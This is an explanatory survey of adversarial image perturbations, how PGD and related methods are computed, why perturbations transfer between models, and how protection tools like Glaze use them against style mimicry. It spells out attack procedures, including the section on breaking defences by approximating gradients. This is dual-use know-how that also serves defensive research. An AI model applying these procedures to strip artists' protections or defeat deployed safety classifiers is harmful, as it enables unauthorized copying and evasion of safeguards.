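# Adversarial image perturbations that transfer between models, and their use to protect artists from style mimicry

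## Background: how models read images and how generators copy a style

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixel values, usually too faint for a person to notice, that alters a neural network's output for the image. To compute one, a person uses a network called the surrogate model. The same perturbation often works on other networks, even ones with a different design and different training data. This effect is called transfer. In *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) attribute much of the interest in transfer to the fact that it lets a person disturb a target model without any access to its internals.

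For about a decade researchers treated these perturbations mainly as a weakness of image classifiers, but some then began using them to protect artists. Image generators can learn a living artist's style from a few pictures, and anyone can then make new images in that style without the artist's consent (style mimicry). Tools such as Glaze add a perturbation to an artwork before the artist posts it, so that a generator trained on the picture learns the style badly. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) report that such tools have been downloaded more than a million times. They found that an imitator could get around the tools they tested with ordinary image-processing software.

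Much of the difficulty is in making a perturbation that works on a model it wasn't designed for. The perturbation has to be computed before the artist posts the image, using a surrogate model that the toolmaker picked, and the imitator chooses the target model afterwards. How much that matters depends on how these models process an image.

### Pixels, scores and gradients

A colour image stores the amounts of red, green and blue in every pixel as three whole numbers between 0 and 255. A picture 512 pixels wide and 512 high therefore has 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers. Listed in a fixed order, these numbers form a vector x, which is a point in a 786,432-dimensional space, and any edit to the picture moves that point.

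An image classifier is a function from that vector to a list of scores, one for each class. A standard last step rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training a classifier requires a single number, called the loss, that measures how wrong it is on a labelled image. The loss is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The training program then calculates, for each of the network's adjustable numbers (its weights), how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The program moves every weight a little against its slope and repeats the process until the loss is low.

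The gradient of the loss can also be calculated with respect to the input image. It has 786,432 entries, one per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. A small perturbation δ changes the loss by roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of the entry times the change in that value. Training changes the weights to lower the loss on fixed images, whereas someone computing a perturbation keeps the weights fixed and changes the image, often to raise the loss.

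A network computes its scores in a series of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. The vector at an intermediate layer is an embedding of the image. Training tends to give images with similar content nearby embeddings, even when their pixels have little in common, so the distance between two embeddings is a useful measure of similarity. Another common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A text model also looks up a vector, likewise called an embedding, for each word or fragment of a word.

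### How large a change may be

An artist will not post a picture that looks spoiled, so whoever computes a perturbation δ keeps it within a limit ε, called the perturbation budget. The limit usually applies to the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single value, so ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Papers write ε as a fraction of the brightness range. At 8/255, every value in the picture can change by up to 8, about 3% of the range, in either direction, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, compared six protection methods at budgets from 2/255 to 18/255.

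The maximum norm is convenient for computation, but like other pixel-by-pixel distances, it is only a rough guide to what people notice. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) give the example of blur, which changes pixel values only a little but changes the look of a picture a great deal. Their alternative, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), compares embeddings. It passes both images through a trained network. At several layers, it normalizes the activations at each position, subtracts one image's from the other's, weights the channels and squares the result. It then averages over positions and adds up the layers. Identical images score 0, and larger values mean a more visible difference.

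To compare such distances with human judgment, Zhang and colleagues showed people a patch of an image with two distorted versions and asked which was closer to the original. Plain pixel distance matched their answers 63.2% of the time. Embedding distances from three standard classifiers matched 67% to 69% of the time before any fitting to the human answers, and people agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. LPIPS is therefore a better measure of how similar images look to people than pixel distance, but still an imperfect one.

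Glaze limits its perturbations by LPIPS, while Kang and colleagues limit theirs by the maximum norm and report LPIPS as a measure of visibility. A perturbation's size on one measure doesn't determine its size on the other. In Kang and colleagues' benchmark, two sets of protected artworks had average strengths of 9.7/255 and 9.1/255 but average LPIPS values of 0.225 and 0.156.

### How a latent diffusion model makes a picture

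The generators used to copy styles are mostly latent diffusion models, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) to save computation. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and training the best of them often took hundreds of days of GPU time, much of it on detail that nobody can see. Stable Diffusion, an openly released family of generators common in research on protection, uses the latent design.

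An image encoder first compresses the picture x into a smaller array of numbers, the latent z₀, and a matching decoder turns latents back into pictures. Together they form a variational autoencoder (VAE), trained so that encoding and then decoding a picture returns nearly the same picture. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, a 512 × 512 picture becomes a latent of 64 × 64 × 4 numbers, 48 times fewer than the picture's color values. Several generators can use the same trained VAE.

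The second step, during training, is to spoil the latent with random noise. For a noise level t,

zₜ = √aₜ · z₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · e

where e is an array of random numbers from the standard normal distribution, of the same shape as the latent. The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows, and 1 − aₜ is the variance of the noise, as *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) points out. With aₜ = 0.99 the latent keeps 99.5% of its size and the noise enters at a tenth of its own. With aₜ near 0 hardly anything but noise remains. The formula jumps to any noise level at once, so training can pick levels at random.

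In the third step a network called the denoiser receives zₜ, the level t and a text condition c, which another network computes from the caption. From these it has to estimate e. Its training loss is the average, over images, noise levels and draws of noise, of

‖e − ê(zₜ, t, c)‖²

where ê is the denoiser's estimate. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) likens the network to a "noise detective" and shows that estimating the noise is equivalent to estimating the clean input. The reason is visible in the formula above: given zₜ and e, one can solve for z₀.

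To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses a prompt to guide the denoiser as it removes the noise in many steps, and decodes the result.

### Teaching a generator one artist's style

A prompt containing a famous painter's name may be enough to copy that painter's style. This fails for artists who are rare in the training data, and Hönig and colleagues note that these artists are often the most vulnerable. Their imitators instead use personalization, which adapts a trained generator to a small set of pictures. The common personalization methods all use the denoising loss just described and differ in which numbers they change.

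Full fine-tuning continues the model's original training, now using the artist's pictures, and updates every weight of the denoiser. In the version that Hönig and colleagues describe, the imitator adds a special phrase to each caption, such as "by" followed by an invented name, and later includes that phrase in prompts to generate images in the artist's style.

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a more careful form of this. It fine-tunes the model on three to five pictures of one subject, such as a particular dog, with the caption "a [V] dog", where [V] is a string so rare that the model has hardly any associations with it. Updating all layers on so few pictures causes the model to repeat the poses in them and gradually lose the ability to draw other dogs. *DreamBooth* therefore adds a second term to the loss, the prior-preservation term, which also trains the model on about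 a thousand pictures that it generated before fine-tuning from the plain prompt "a dog". The whole procedure took about five minutes on one A100, a data-centre GPU.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model without changing its original weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues proposed it for language models in *LoRA* (2021), and users of image generators later adopted it. For a weight matrix W₀, it learns an addition BA, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one, and the network runs with W₀ + BA. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million entries, while B and A at rank 4 have 8,000 between them. Training uses less memory as a result, so people can personalize a model on cheaper hardware. They get a small file that they can share and attach to the same base model.

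Textual inversion changes the model least. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, froze the entire generator and learned only the embedding of one made-up word, S\*, from three to five pictures. With training captions of the form "A painting in the style of S\*", the word came to represent an artist's style. The method took roughly two hours per concept and captured a concept's general character better than its exact shape, which Gal and colleagues considered often enough for art. They also foresaw that people might train on an artist's images without consent instead of paying for the work. When Ruiz and colleagues asked people which method better reproduced a given subject, 68% of the answers favoured DreamBooth and 22% textual inversion, though the subjects were objects and pets rather than styles.

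A few pictures are enough to copy a style because the generator has already learned, from hundreds of millions of captioned images, how brushwork, line and colour vary. The clearest evidence is textual inversion, which changes none of the generator's weights. The generator must therefore already have been able to draw in the new style, and the pictures only serve to find that ability. Consistent with this, Hönig and colleagues fine-tuned on 18 pictures per artist, and Kang and colleagues personalized on a single artwork. For some artists in the Hönig study, however, imitation was poor even from unprotected pictures.

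### Evasion, poisoning and who attacks whom

Evasion means perturbing an input so that a trained model, whose weights are already fixed, misreads it. The survey by Gu and colleagues covers this case. Poisoning means perturbing training data so that a model trained on it learns something wrong or learns less. The perturbation comes before the weights are updated, and the person who trains the model decides how to update them.

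Protection against style mimicry is poisoning by this definition, because the imitator trains on the protected pictures. But it often also involves evasion. Personalization normally leaves the image encoder unchanged, so a perturbation can shift the latent that the already trained encoder produces, and the denoiser then trains on the wrong latents. This matters for transfer because different generators can share an encoder. Hönig and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 do.

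The literature has no settled names for the two sides. The Glaze paper calls style mimicry the attack and its own tool a defence. The papers on Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, two other protection tools, call their own methods attacks, because adversarial machine learning tends to use that word for anything that disrupts a model. A "stronger attack" may therefore help artists in one paper and harm them in another. Hönig and colleagues avoid both words and write of protections and style forgers. This report mostly follows their usage. "Protection" means what the artist adds, "imitator" means the person who copies, and "purification" means processing that removes or weakens the perturbation.

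### Judging whether the style came through

Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two collections of images. A classifier named Inception turns each image into an embedding. FID summarizes each collection's embeddings by their mean and covariance, then measures how far apart the two summaries are. A higher FID means the generated images, as a group, look less like the reference set.

CLIP similarity is the cosine similarity between embeddings from CLIP, an OpenAI model that maps images and captions into a shared space. Researchers compute it between generated and real pictures (CLIP-I) or between a picture and its prompt (CLIP-T). It reflects a picture's subject more reliably than its style. Ruiz and colleagues warn that it may not distinguish two different yellow clocks, and Hönig and colleagues judged it too unreliable to measure style mimicry.

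Human preference is the remaining measure. Hönig and colleagues showed people pairs of generated images, one from a model trained on protected art and one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected art, and asked which fitted the artist's style better or, in a separate study, which had the higher quality. The protection has made no difference if people choose the image from the model trained on protected art half the time, and it has worked if they almost never choose it. Each artist's score on each question comes from 50 votes, five for each of ten prompts. The voters were crowd workers because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study that exposes the limits of the tools. Hönig and colleagues argue that lay opinion still counts because most people who might buy an imitation are not artists.

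## How a perturbation that fools a classifier is computed

The method that made the problem widely known is a search for the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image x that a classifier f labelled correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest perturbation that would produce it:

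minimize ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

Pixel values here run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, and ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of δ. The second condition keeps the result a valid picture. Solving this problem exactly is hard, so they minimized the sum c·‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l) instead. The first term keeps the picture close to the original, and the second falls as the classifier assigns a higher probability to the label l. They used L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimizer, and searched for a value of c that gave the label l with little distortion.

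The method worked on every image and network tested. AlexNet, a leading classifier at the time, labelled every photograph in one perturbed set "ostrich", although the average distortion was only 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps. Random changes caused far fewer errors. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly after random noise had made them hardly readable to people, but it got none right after a computed perturbation about a sixteenth as strong.

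Szegedy and colleagues also found the first evidence of transfer between neural networks. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained small networks on each. Perturbations computed on one network fooled a network with different layer sizes, trained on the same half, 26.2% of the time. They fooled a network trained on the other half 5.9% of the time, compared with about 2.5% for random noise of the same strength. When the researchers scaled the same perturbations up from a strength of about 0.06 to 0.1, the two rates rose to 98% and 43%, while the rate for random noise stayed below 3%. Larger perturbations therefore transferred much more often, though size is only part of the explanation, as the next section shows.

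### The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the misclassified images sit in rare pockets scattered densely through the space of images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler explanation based on linearity in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A linear score multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products, so changing each value by δᵢ changes the score by the sum of wᵢδᵢ. If no value may change by more than ε, the score rises most when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n values and an average weight size of m, the score rises by ε·m·n. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel's change stays the same.

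For example, a 224 × 224 pixel colour picture has n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and ε = 2/255, or about 0.0078. Changing one value by ε moves the score by only a = 0.0000784. But if every value changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.0000784, or about 11.8.

With random signs, most of the contributions cancel. Each is +a or −a with equal probability and so has variance a². The variances of independent contributions add up to n·a², which gives a standard deviation of √n·a, or about 0.03. The computed perturbation is stronger by a factor of n·a divided by √n·a, which is √n, or about 388. For random noise to have a typical effect of 11.8, it would need to be 388 times larger, about three times the whole brightness range. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that a picture shows a cat, a change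 of 11.8 multiplies those odds by more than 100,000, and a change of 0.03 multiplies them by 1.03. (The factor is exactly √n only when all weights have the same size. In general it is the sum of the weights' sizes divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, which is never more than √n.)

A neural network isn't linear, but its gradient gives the best linear approximation near a given image. Putting the gradient in place of the weights gives the fast gradient sign method:

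x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where L is the loss, y is the correct label and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. It takes a single gradient calculation. With ε = 0.25, a budget that leaves handwritten digits readable, Goodfellow and colleagues brought a simple linear classifier to an error rate of 99.9% and a deeper network to 89.4%. The deeper network gave its wrong answers with an average confidence of 97.6%. On a photograph, a step about as large as the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image can store changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large classifier.

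The success of such a crude method is evidence for the linear explanation, but the explanation isn't literally true. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its fast-gradient version usually lie in different regions, and that the path between them is more non-linear than a path in a random direction. The method only needs the signs of the gradient to stay mostly correct over a distance of ε. When they don't, taking smaller steps and recalculating the gradient after each one helps.

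### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the many-step version the standard tool. It is called projected gradient descent, or PGD, although in its basic form it climbs the loss. For an image x with correct label y, a budget ε in the maximum norm, a step size α and N steps, it works as follows:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value of x. Call the result x₀.
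2. Calculate the gradient of the loss L(xₖ, y) with respect to the pixel values.
3. Add α to every value whose gradient entry is positive and subtract α from every value whose entry is negative.
4. Move any value that now differs from the original by more than ε back to the edge of the budget, and any value outside the valid brightness range back into it. The result is xₖ₊₁. (This is the projection.)
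5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been N steps. The last image is the perturbed picture.

This is the untargeted variant, which succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. The targeted variant aims for a particular wrong label t. It calculates the gradient of L(xₖ, t) in step 2 and reverses the signs in step 3, so that the loss for t falls. A targeted success is also an untargeted one. For this reason, papers that propose attacks usually report targeted results and papers that propose defences report untargeted ones, as *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) points out.

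The algorithm doesn't need a label, because L can be any number that has a gradient with respect to the pixels, such as the distance between the embeddings of the perturbed picture and another picture. Tramèr and colleagues used this kind of loss against several defences. It also makes the method useful for protecting art, because a generator's image encoder produces a latent, not a label.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour images of ten kinds of object, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8/255 and steps of 2/255, with 7 steps during training and 20 for the hardest test. They also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses for each image were nearly the same, but the perturbations pointed in almost perpendicular directions. They conjectured from this that no other method based on gradients alone would do much better. These results also mean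 that a single image has many different perturbations that work about equally well on the surrogate model.

Another approach, used by Szegedy and colleagues, is to penalize the size of the perturbation instead of setting a fixed limit on it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a refined version. Clipping pixel values after every step can disrupt optimizers that carry momentum from one step to the next, so one of the paper's solutions is to write each perturbed value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always stays between 0 and 1, and optimize w.

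### One perturbation for many images

All of these methods compute a new perturbation for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) instead presents an algorithm for finding one perturbation v that changes a classifier's label for most images. The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images. Whenever adding v leaves an image's label unchanged, it finds the smallest extra perturbation that changes the label, adds this to v, and shrinks v to fit the budget. It repeats the pass until v fools the classifier on enough of the images.

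With 10,000 training images and a budget of 10/255, the resulting perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of new images, depending on the network. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from 500 training images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, changed the labels of more than 30%. Perturbations computed for one network also transferred to others, where they changed between 39% and 74% of the labels. Most of the relabeled images fell into a few dominant classes, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect take up large regions of the image space.

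Fine-tuning one network on images carrying ten different universal perturbations made it only a little more robust. A new universal perturbation computed for the fine-tuned network still fooled it on 76.2% of images, compared with 93.7% before fine-tuning.

### Adversarial training

The main defence of classifiers is adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images with their correct labels and recomputing the perturbations as the network changes. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two levels:

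minimize over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights. PGD approximates the inner maximum by finding a bad perturbation for each training image, and ordinary training then lowers the loss on the perturbed images. With 7 steps of PGD, every update of the weights takes eight gradient calculations instead of one.

The inner search has to be strong. In their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on fast-gradient images and cut a digit classifier's error on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more. But when Mądry and colleagues trained with the fast gradient sign method at larger budgets, the network learned to handle those perturbations and had no resistance to PGD. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% of images perturbed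 with the fast gradient sign method and 45.8% of images perturbed with 20 steps of PGD. With ordinary training, the same design correctly classified 95.2% of clean images.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack perturbs each one within the budget. It depends on the attack used. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), the robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 classifier ranges from 60.44% to 48.10%. A stronger attack can only lower the number, so any published figure is an upper limit. Most researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack methods, to make results comparable.

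RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it too. In April 2026 its best CIFAR-10 entry, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, had 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.68% accuracy on clean images. An ordinary classifier had 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is lower on harder datasets. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which surveys 186 models from the leaderboard, lists a best score of 44.78% at the same budget for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best score is 62.12% at the smaller budget of 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a higher ImageNet score, 71.0%, for a very large network trained on web-scale data.

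Robustness also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. On ImageNet, Bunzel found that robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than normally trained models of the same design. He also notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the standard rankings give little evidence of progress in 2025 and 2026. The ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were still trained with the same basic method, PGD, using three steps per image.

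### The record of broken defences

Many other defences looked better than adversarial training when they came out, but most failed once someone designed an attack specifically for them. Adaptive evaluation means testing a defence against an attacker who knows about it and adjusts to it.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting perturbed images and evaded all of them. They considered an attacker who is unaware of the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its type but not its trained weights. The third attacker trains a similar detector as a surrogate and relies on perturbations that fool the surrogate also fooling the original. One defence added an extra class, "adversarial", to a digit classifier, and caught 98.5% of the perturbed images that Carlini and Wagner had computed on the undefended classifier.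 They then computed perturbations on the defended classifier. These succeeded every time, and their average size rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. The detector had learned to recognize the output of one procedure, so a slightly different procedure was enough to avoid it.

The people who built these detectors had to commit to a design first, and the opponent could then adapt to it. An artist who protects a picture from an imitator is in the same position. The artist is worse off in one respect, because the owner of a classifier can replace it after an attack succeeds, but an artist can't recall copies of a picture that other people have already downloaded.

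By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included some adaptive evaluation, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen defences they chose from leading machine learning conferences, mostly with simpler attacks than the original papers had tried. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

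Several of the defences made the gradient useless without removing the weakness. One of them, k-winners-take-all, sets all but the largest activations in each layer to zero, which makes the output jump around, so the gradient is no guide. An opponent can still search by trying changes to the image and checking the model's scores. RobustBench lists a model of this type at 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 7.40% after a longer search. If a defence processes the image with a step that has no usable gradient, such as some kinds of noise removal, the opponent can run the step as normal but calculate the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. If the processing is random, the opponent can average the gradient over many random draws. Both methods had already been published when the thirteen papers came out, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the problem was how people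 tested defences, not a lack of tools.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences have now been broken. Adversarial training with PGD has held up much better. RobustBench lists the model from Mądry and colleagues' paper at 44.04% accuracy under attack, close to the 45.8% they reported in 2017.

Breaking a defence used to take an expert's time, and Tramèr and colleagues thought nobody could automate it, because every attack needs tuning to its target. Carlini and colleagues tested this by giving language-model agents the original research code for 51 defences to break. The best agent broke 21% of them in early 2025, and language models have become far more capable since.

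## Why a perturbation works on models it was not computed for

To measure transfer, researchers take the perturbed images that fool the surrogate model and calculate the share that also fool the target model. Gu and colleagues call this share the fooling rate. Explaining why the rate is often high is harder than measuring it, because two networks that start training from different random weights end up with different weights, and the perturbation follows the gradient of only one of them.

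A linear classifier shows how little the two models need to have in common. Take again the example with n = 150,528 pixel values and equal-sized weights. At a budget of 2/255, each value moved the score by a = 0.0000784, the whole computed perturbation by 11.8 and random noise typically by 0.03. Now suppose that a second classifier has weights of the same size, and that their signs agree with the first classifier's on a fraction p of the pixel values. Where the signs agree, the perturbation moves the second score in the intended direction. Where they differ, it moves the score back. The total shift is

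p·n·a − (1 − p)·n·a = (2p − 1)·n·a

Complete agreement (p = 1) gives the original 11.8, and the agreement expected by chance (p = 0.5) gives zero. But p = 0.55 still gives about 1.2, which is 39 times the typical effect of noise, even though the two lists of weights are then nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 2p − 1 = 0.1.

A shift of 1.2 may not change the answer. Suppose both classifiers give log-odds of 3, a probability of 95%, that the picture shows a cat. A budget of about 0.5/255 is enough to cancel this on the surrogate, but the target requires about 5/255. A perturbation that only just fools the surrogate will therefore fail on the target, while one computed at 8/255 will fool both. This fits the finding by Szegedy and colleagues that larger perturbations transfer much more often. The arithmetic doesn't explain why the signs agree more often than chance.

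### Similar gradients or similar boundaries

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared the gradients of five ImageNet classifiers: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For most images, the gradients of any two models were almost perpendicular. This is evidence against one possible explanation of transfer, that models trained for the same task have similar gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues had explained transfer in roughly this way, by the alignment between the perturbation and the models' weights.

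The perturbations transferred anyway. Liu and colleagues used 100 photographs that all five models had classified correctly. After they perturbed the photographs on one model, the other models' accuracy fell to between 5% and 39%. The perturbations were strong, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 of the 255 brightness steps. Perturbations of less than 2 steps also fooled the model they were computed on but did not transfer well. As the linear example shows, even a small cosine similarity can add up to a large effect over many pixels.

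To see what the models shared, Liu and colleagues altered a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction perpendicular to it. They recorded each model's label at every point of the resulting plane. The boundary of the region with the correct label was in nearly the same place for all five models, and it was closer to the photograph along the gradient than along the random direction. The first wrong label along the gradient was "orange" for all three ResNets. Farther out, the labels differed from model to model. VGG-16's correct region also had a small hole that the other models' regions lacked, and a perturbation that lands in such a hole fools only VGG-16.

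The map also helps explain why a perturbation that makes another model wrong rarely makes it give the label the attacker chose. Each model gave only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 possible labels across the whole plane. When Liu and colleagues computed perturbations for a chosen label on one surrogate, the other models gave that label at most 4% of the time, although using several surrogates at once raises the rate considerably. They also submitted the targeted images computed on VGG-16 to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model and training data they did not know. Clarifai gave irrelevant labels to 57% of the images, but a label close to the chosen one to only 2%.

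*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured the size of the space of perturbations that work on two models. It counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations of a given length fool a network on the same image. A perturbation of that length raises the loss roughly in proportion to the cosine of its angle with the gradient. If a perturbation along the gradient raises the loss five times as much as needed, one with a cosine of 1/5 is still enough, and up to 5² = 25 mutually perpendicular perturbations can have that cosine.

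For two fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, the surrogate had an average of 44 such directions, of which about 25 also worked on the target. Random combinations of the directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. The perturbations therefore fill a continuous region with many dimensions, a large part of which the two networks share. The often-quoted figure of 25 dimensions comes from these simple networks. For two convolutional networks, a design more typical of image models, the surrogate had about 15 directions, and only 2.24 of them transferred on average.

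Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the boundaries of different models. From a typical digit, the surrogate's boundary lay 1.64 away in the direction of the perturbation, and the target's boundary lay on average another 0.32 away. When the target had gone through an early form of adversarial training, the gap grew to 0.63. The perturbations had a length of 5, so they went well past both boundaries. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were closer to each other than to the image even when measured in random directions.

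Similar boundaries explain why perturbations transfer, but not why separately trained models place their boundaries similarly. An experiment in the same paper suggests that the data causes this similarity. Without using any model, Tramèr and colleagues shifted pictures of 3s and 7s, each towards the average picture of the other digit. This lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier from 98% to 39%, a fully connected network from 99% to 43%, and a convolutional network from nearly 100% to 76%.

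They also built a case in which transfer fails. They changed two pixels at the centre of each digit so that the two values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A quadratic classifier can multiply the two values and tell the digits apart by the sign of the product. A linear classifier can't use this clue, so it relies on the shape of the digit. Small perturbations fooled both classifiers, but the ones that fooled one did not affect the other. Before the pixels were changed, perturbations had transferred between the same two kinds of classifier more than 60% of the time. Two vulnerable models must therefore also rely on some of the same clues for a perturbation to transfer between them.

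### Useful patterns that people overlook

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that ordinary photographs contain many such clues that people don't notice. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if the average stays positive even when someone chooses the worst perturbation within the budget for every image:

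average of [ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

Ordinary training teaches a classifier to use any feature that helps it predict labels, whether or not that feature is robust to small changes in the image. If photographs of cats have a faint texture that photographs of dogs lack, a classifier will use it, and a perturbation can add or remove the texture without changing what a person sees. Other classifiers trained on similar photographs will probably learn to use the same texture, so the perturbation will work on them too.

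Their main experiment tests whether perturbations really contain such features. On CIFAR-10, it goes as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Assign every training image a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as moving every class to the next one on the list.
3. Use gradient descent to compute a small perturbation that makes the classifier give the image its target class.
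4. Label the perturbed image with the target class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on this set, and test it on ordinary, unperturbed images with their true labels.

The new classifier was right 63.3% of the time with random targets and 43.7% with the fixed rule, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original set. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9%, 64.4% and 96.6%.

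The result from the fixed rule is lower, but it is the stronger evidence. Suppose the rule labels every dog "cat". All the training images labelled "cat" then show dogs with a faint perturbation towards "cat". A network that learned from the visible animal would call real dogs cats and get nearly every test image wrong. A network that recognizes real cats must have learned from patterns in the perturbations, and those patterns must also be present in real photographs of cats.

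Ilyas and colleagues then linked this to transfer. They trained five network designs on the fixed-rule set that they had computed with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from this set were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's perturbations when trained normally. Five designs make a small sample, but shared features would produce this pattern.

Two published objections refined the result. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also carried faint traces of features that people can see. He trained a linear classifier using only ten features shown to be robust. When trained on the random-target set, it reached 23.5% accuracy on real test images, so visible features account for part of that result. When trained on the fixed-rule set, it reached only 6.8%, below chance, and Goh accepted that hidden features probably explain most of the 43.7%.

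*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that perturbations don't have to contain useful features. At every step, Nakkiran moved the image towards the wrong class on one network while keeping it in the right class on ten others. The resulting perturbations fooled the first network 98.6% of the time. On freshly trained networks, they produced the intended label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard PGD. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new classifier scored 2.5% on real images. It had learned to match the visible content to the wrong training labels, so it classified dogs as cats.

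Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all perturbations work through features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations strengthen the evidence linking features to transfer, because the ones that didn't transfer were also the ones that a new network could learn nothing from. They seem to be right, because the objection refutes only the claim that all adversarial perturbations are features and supports the narrower claim that the transferable ones are.

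Nakkiran also pointed out that perturbations can poison training data without any change to the labels. If someone perturbs every training image towards the next class but keeps its correct label, a network learns to link the hidden features of one class with the name of another. Going by the figures of the original experiment, it would then give real images that wrong name 43.7% of the time.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common the two kinds of perturbation are. They trained four extra copies of each classifier from different random starting weights and compared the copies' average output before and after a perturbation. If the output changes about as much as it would between real images of the two classes, the perturbation has altered features that all the copies use. If it hardly changes, the perturbation exploits a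 flaw, or bug, in one particular network. At small budgets, a sizable share of successful PGD perturbations exploited such bugs. Above a certain size, most altered shared features. This is another reason, besides the linear one, why larger perturbations transfer better.

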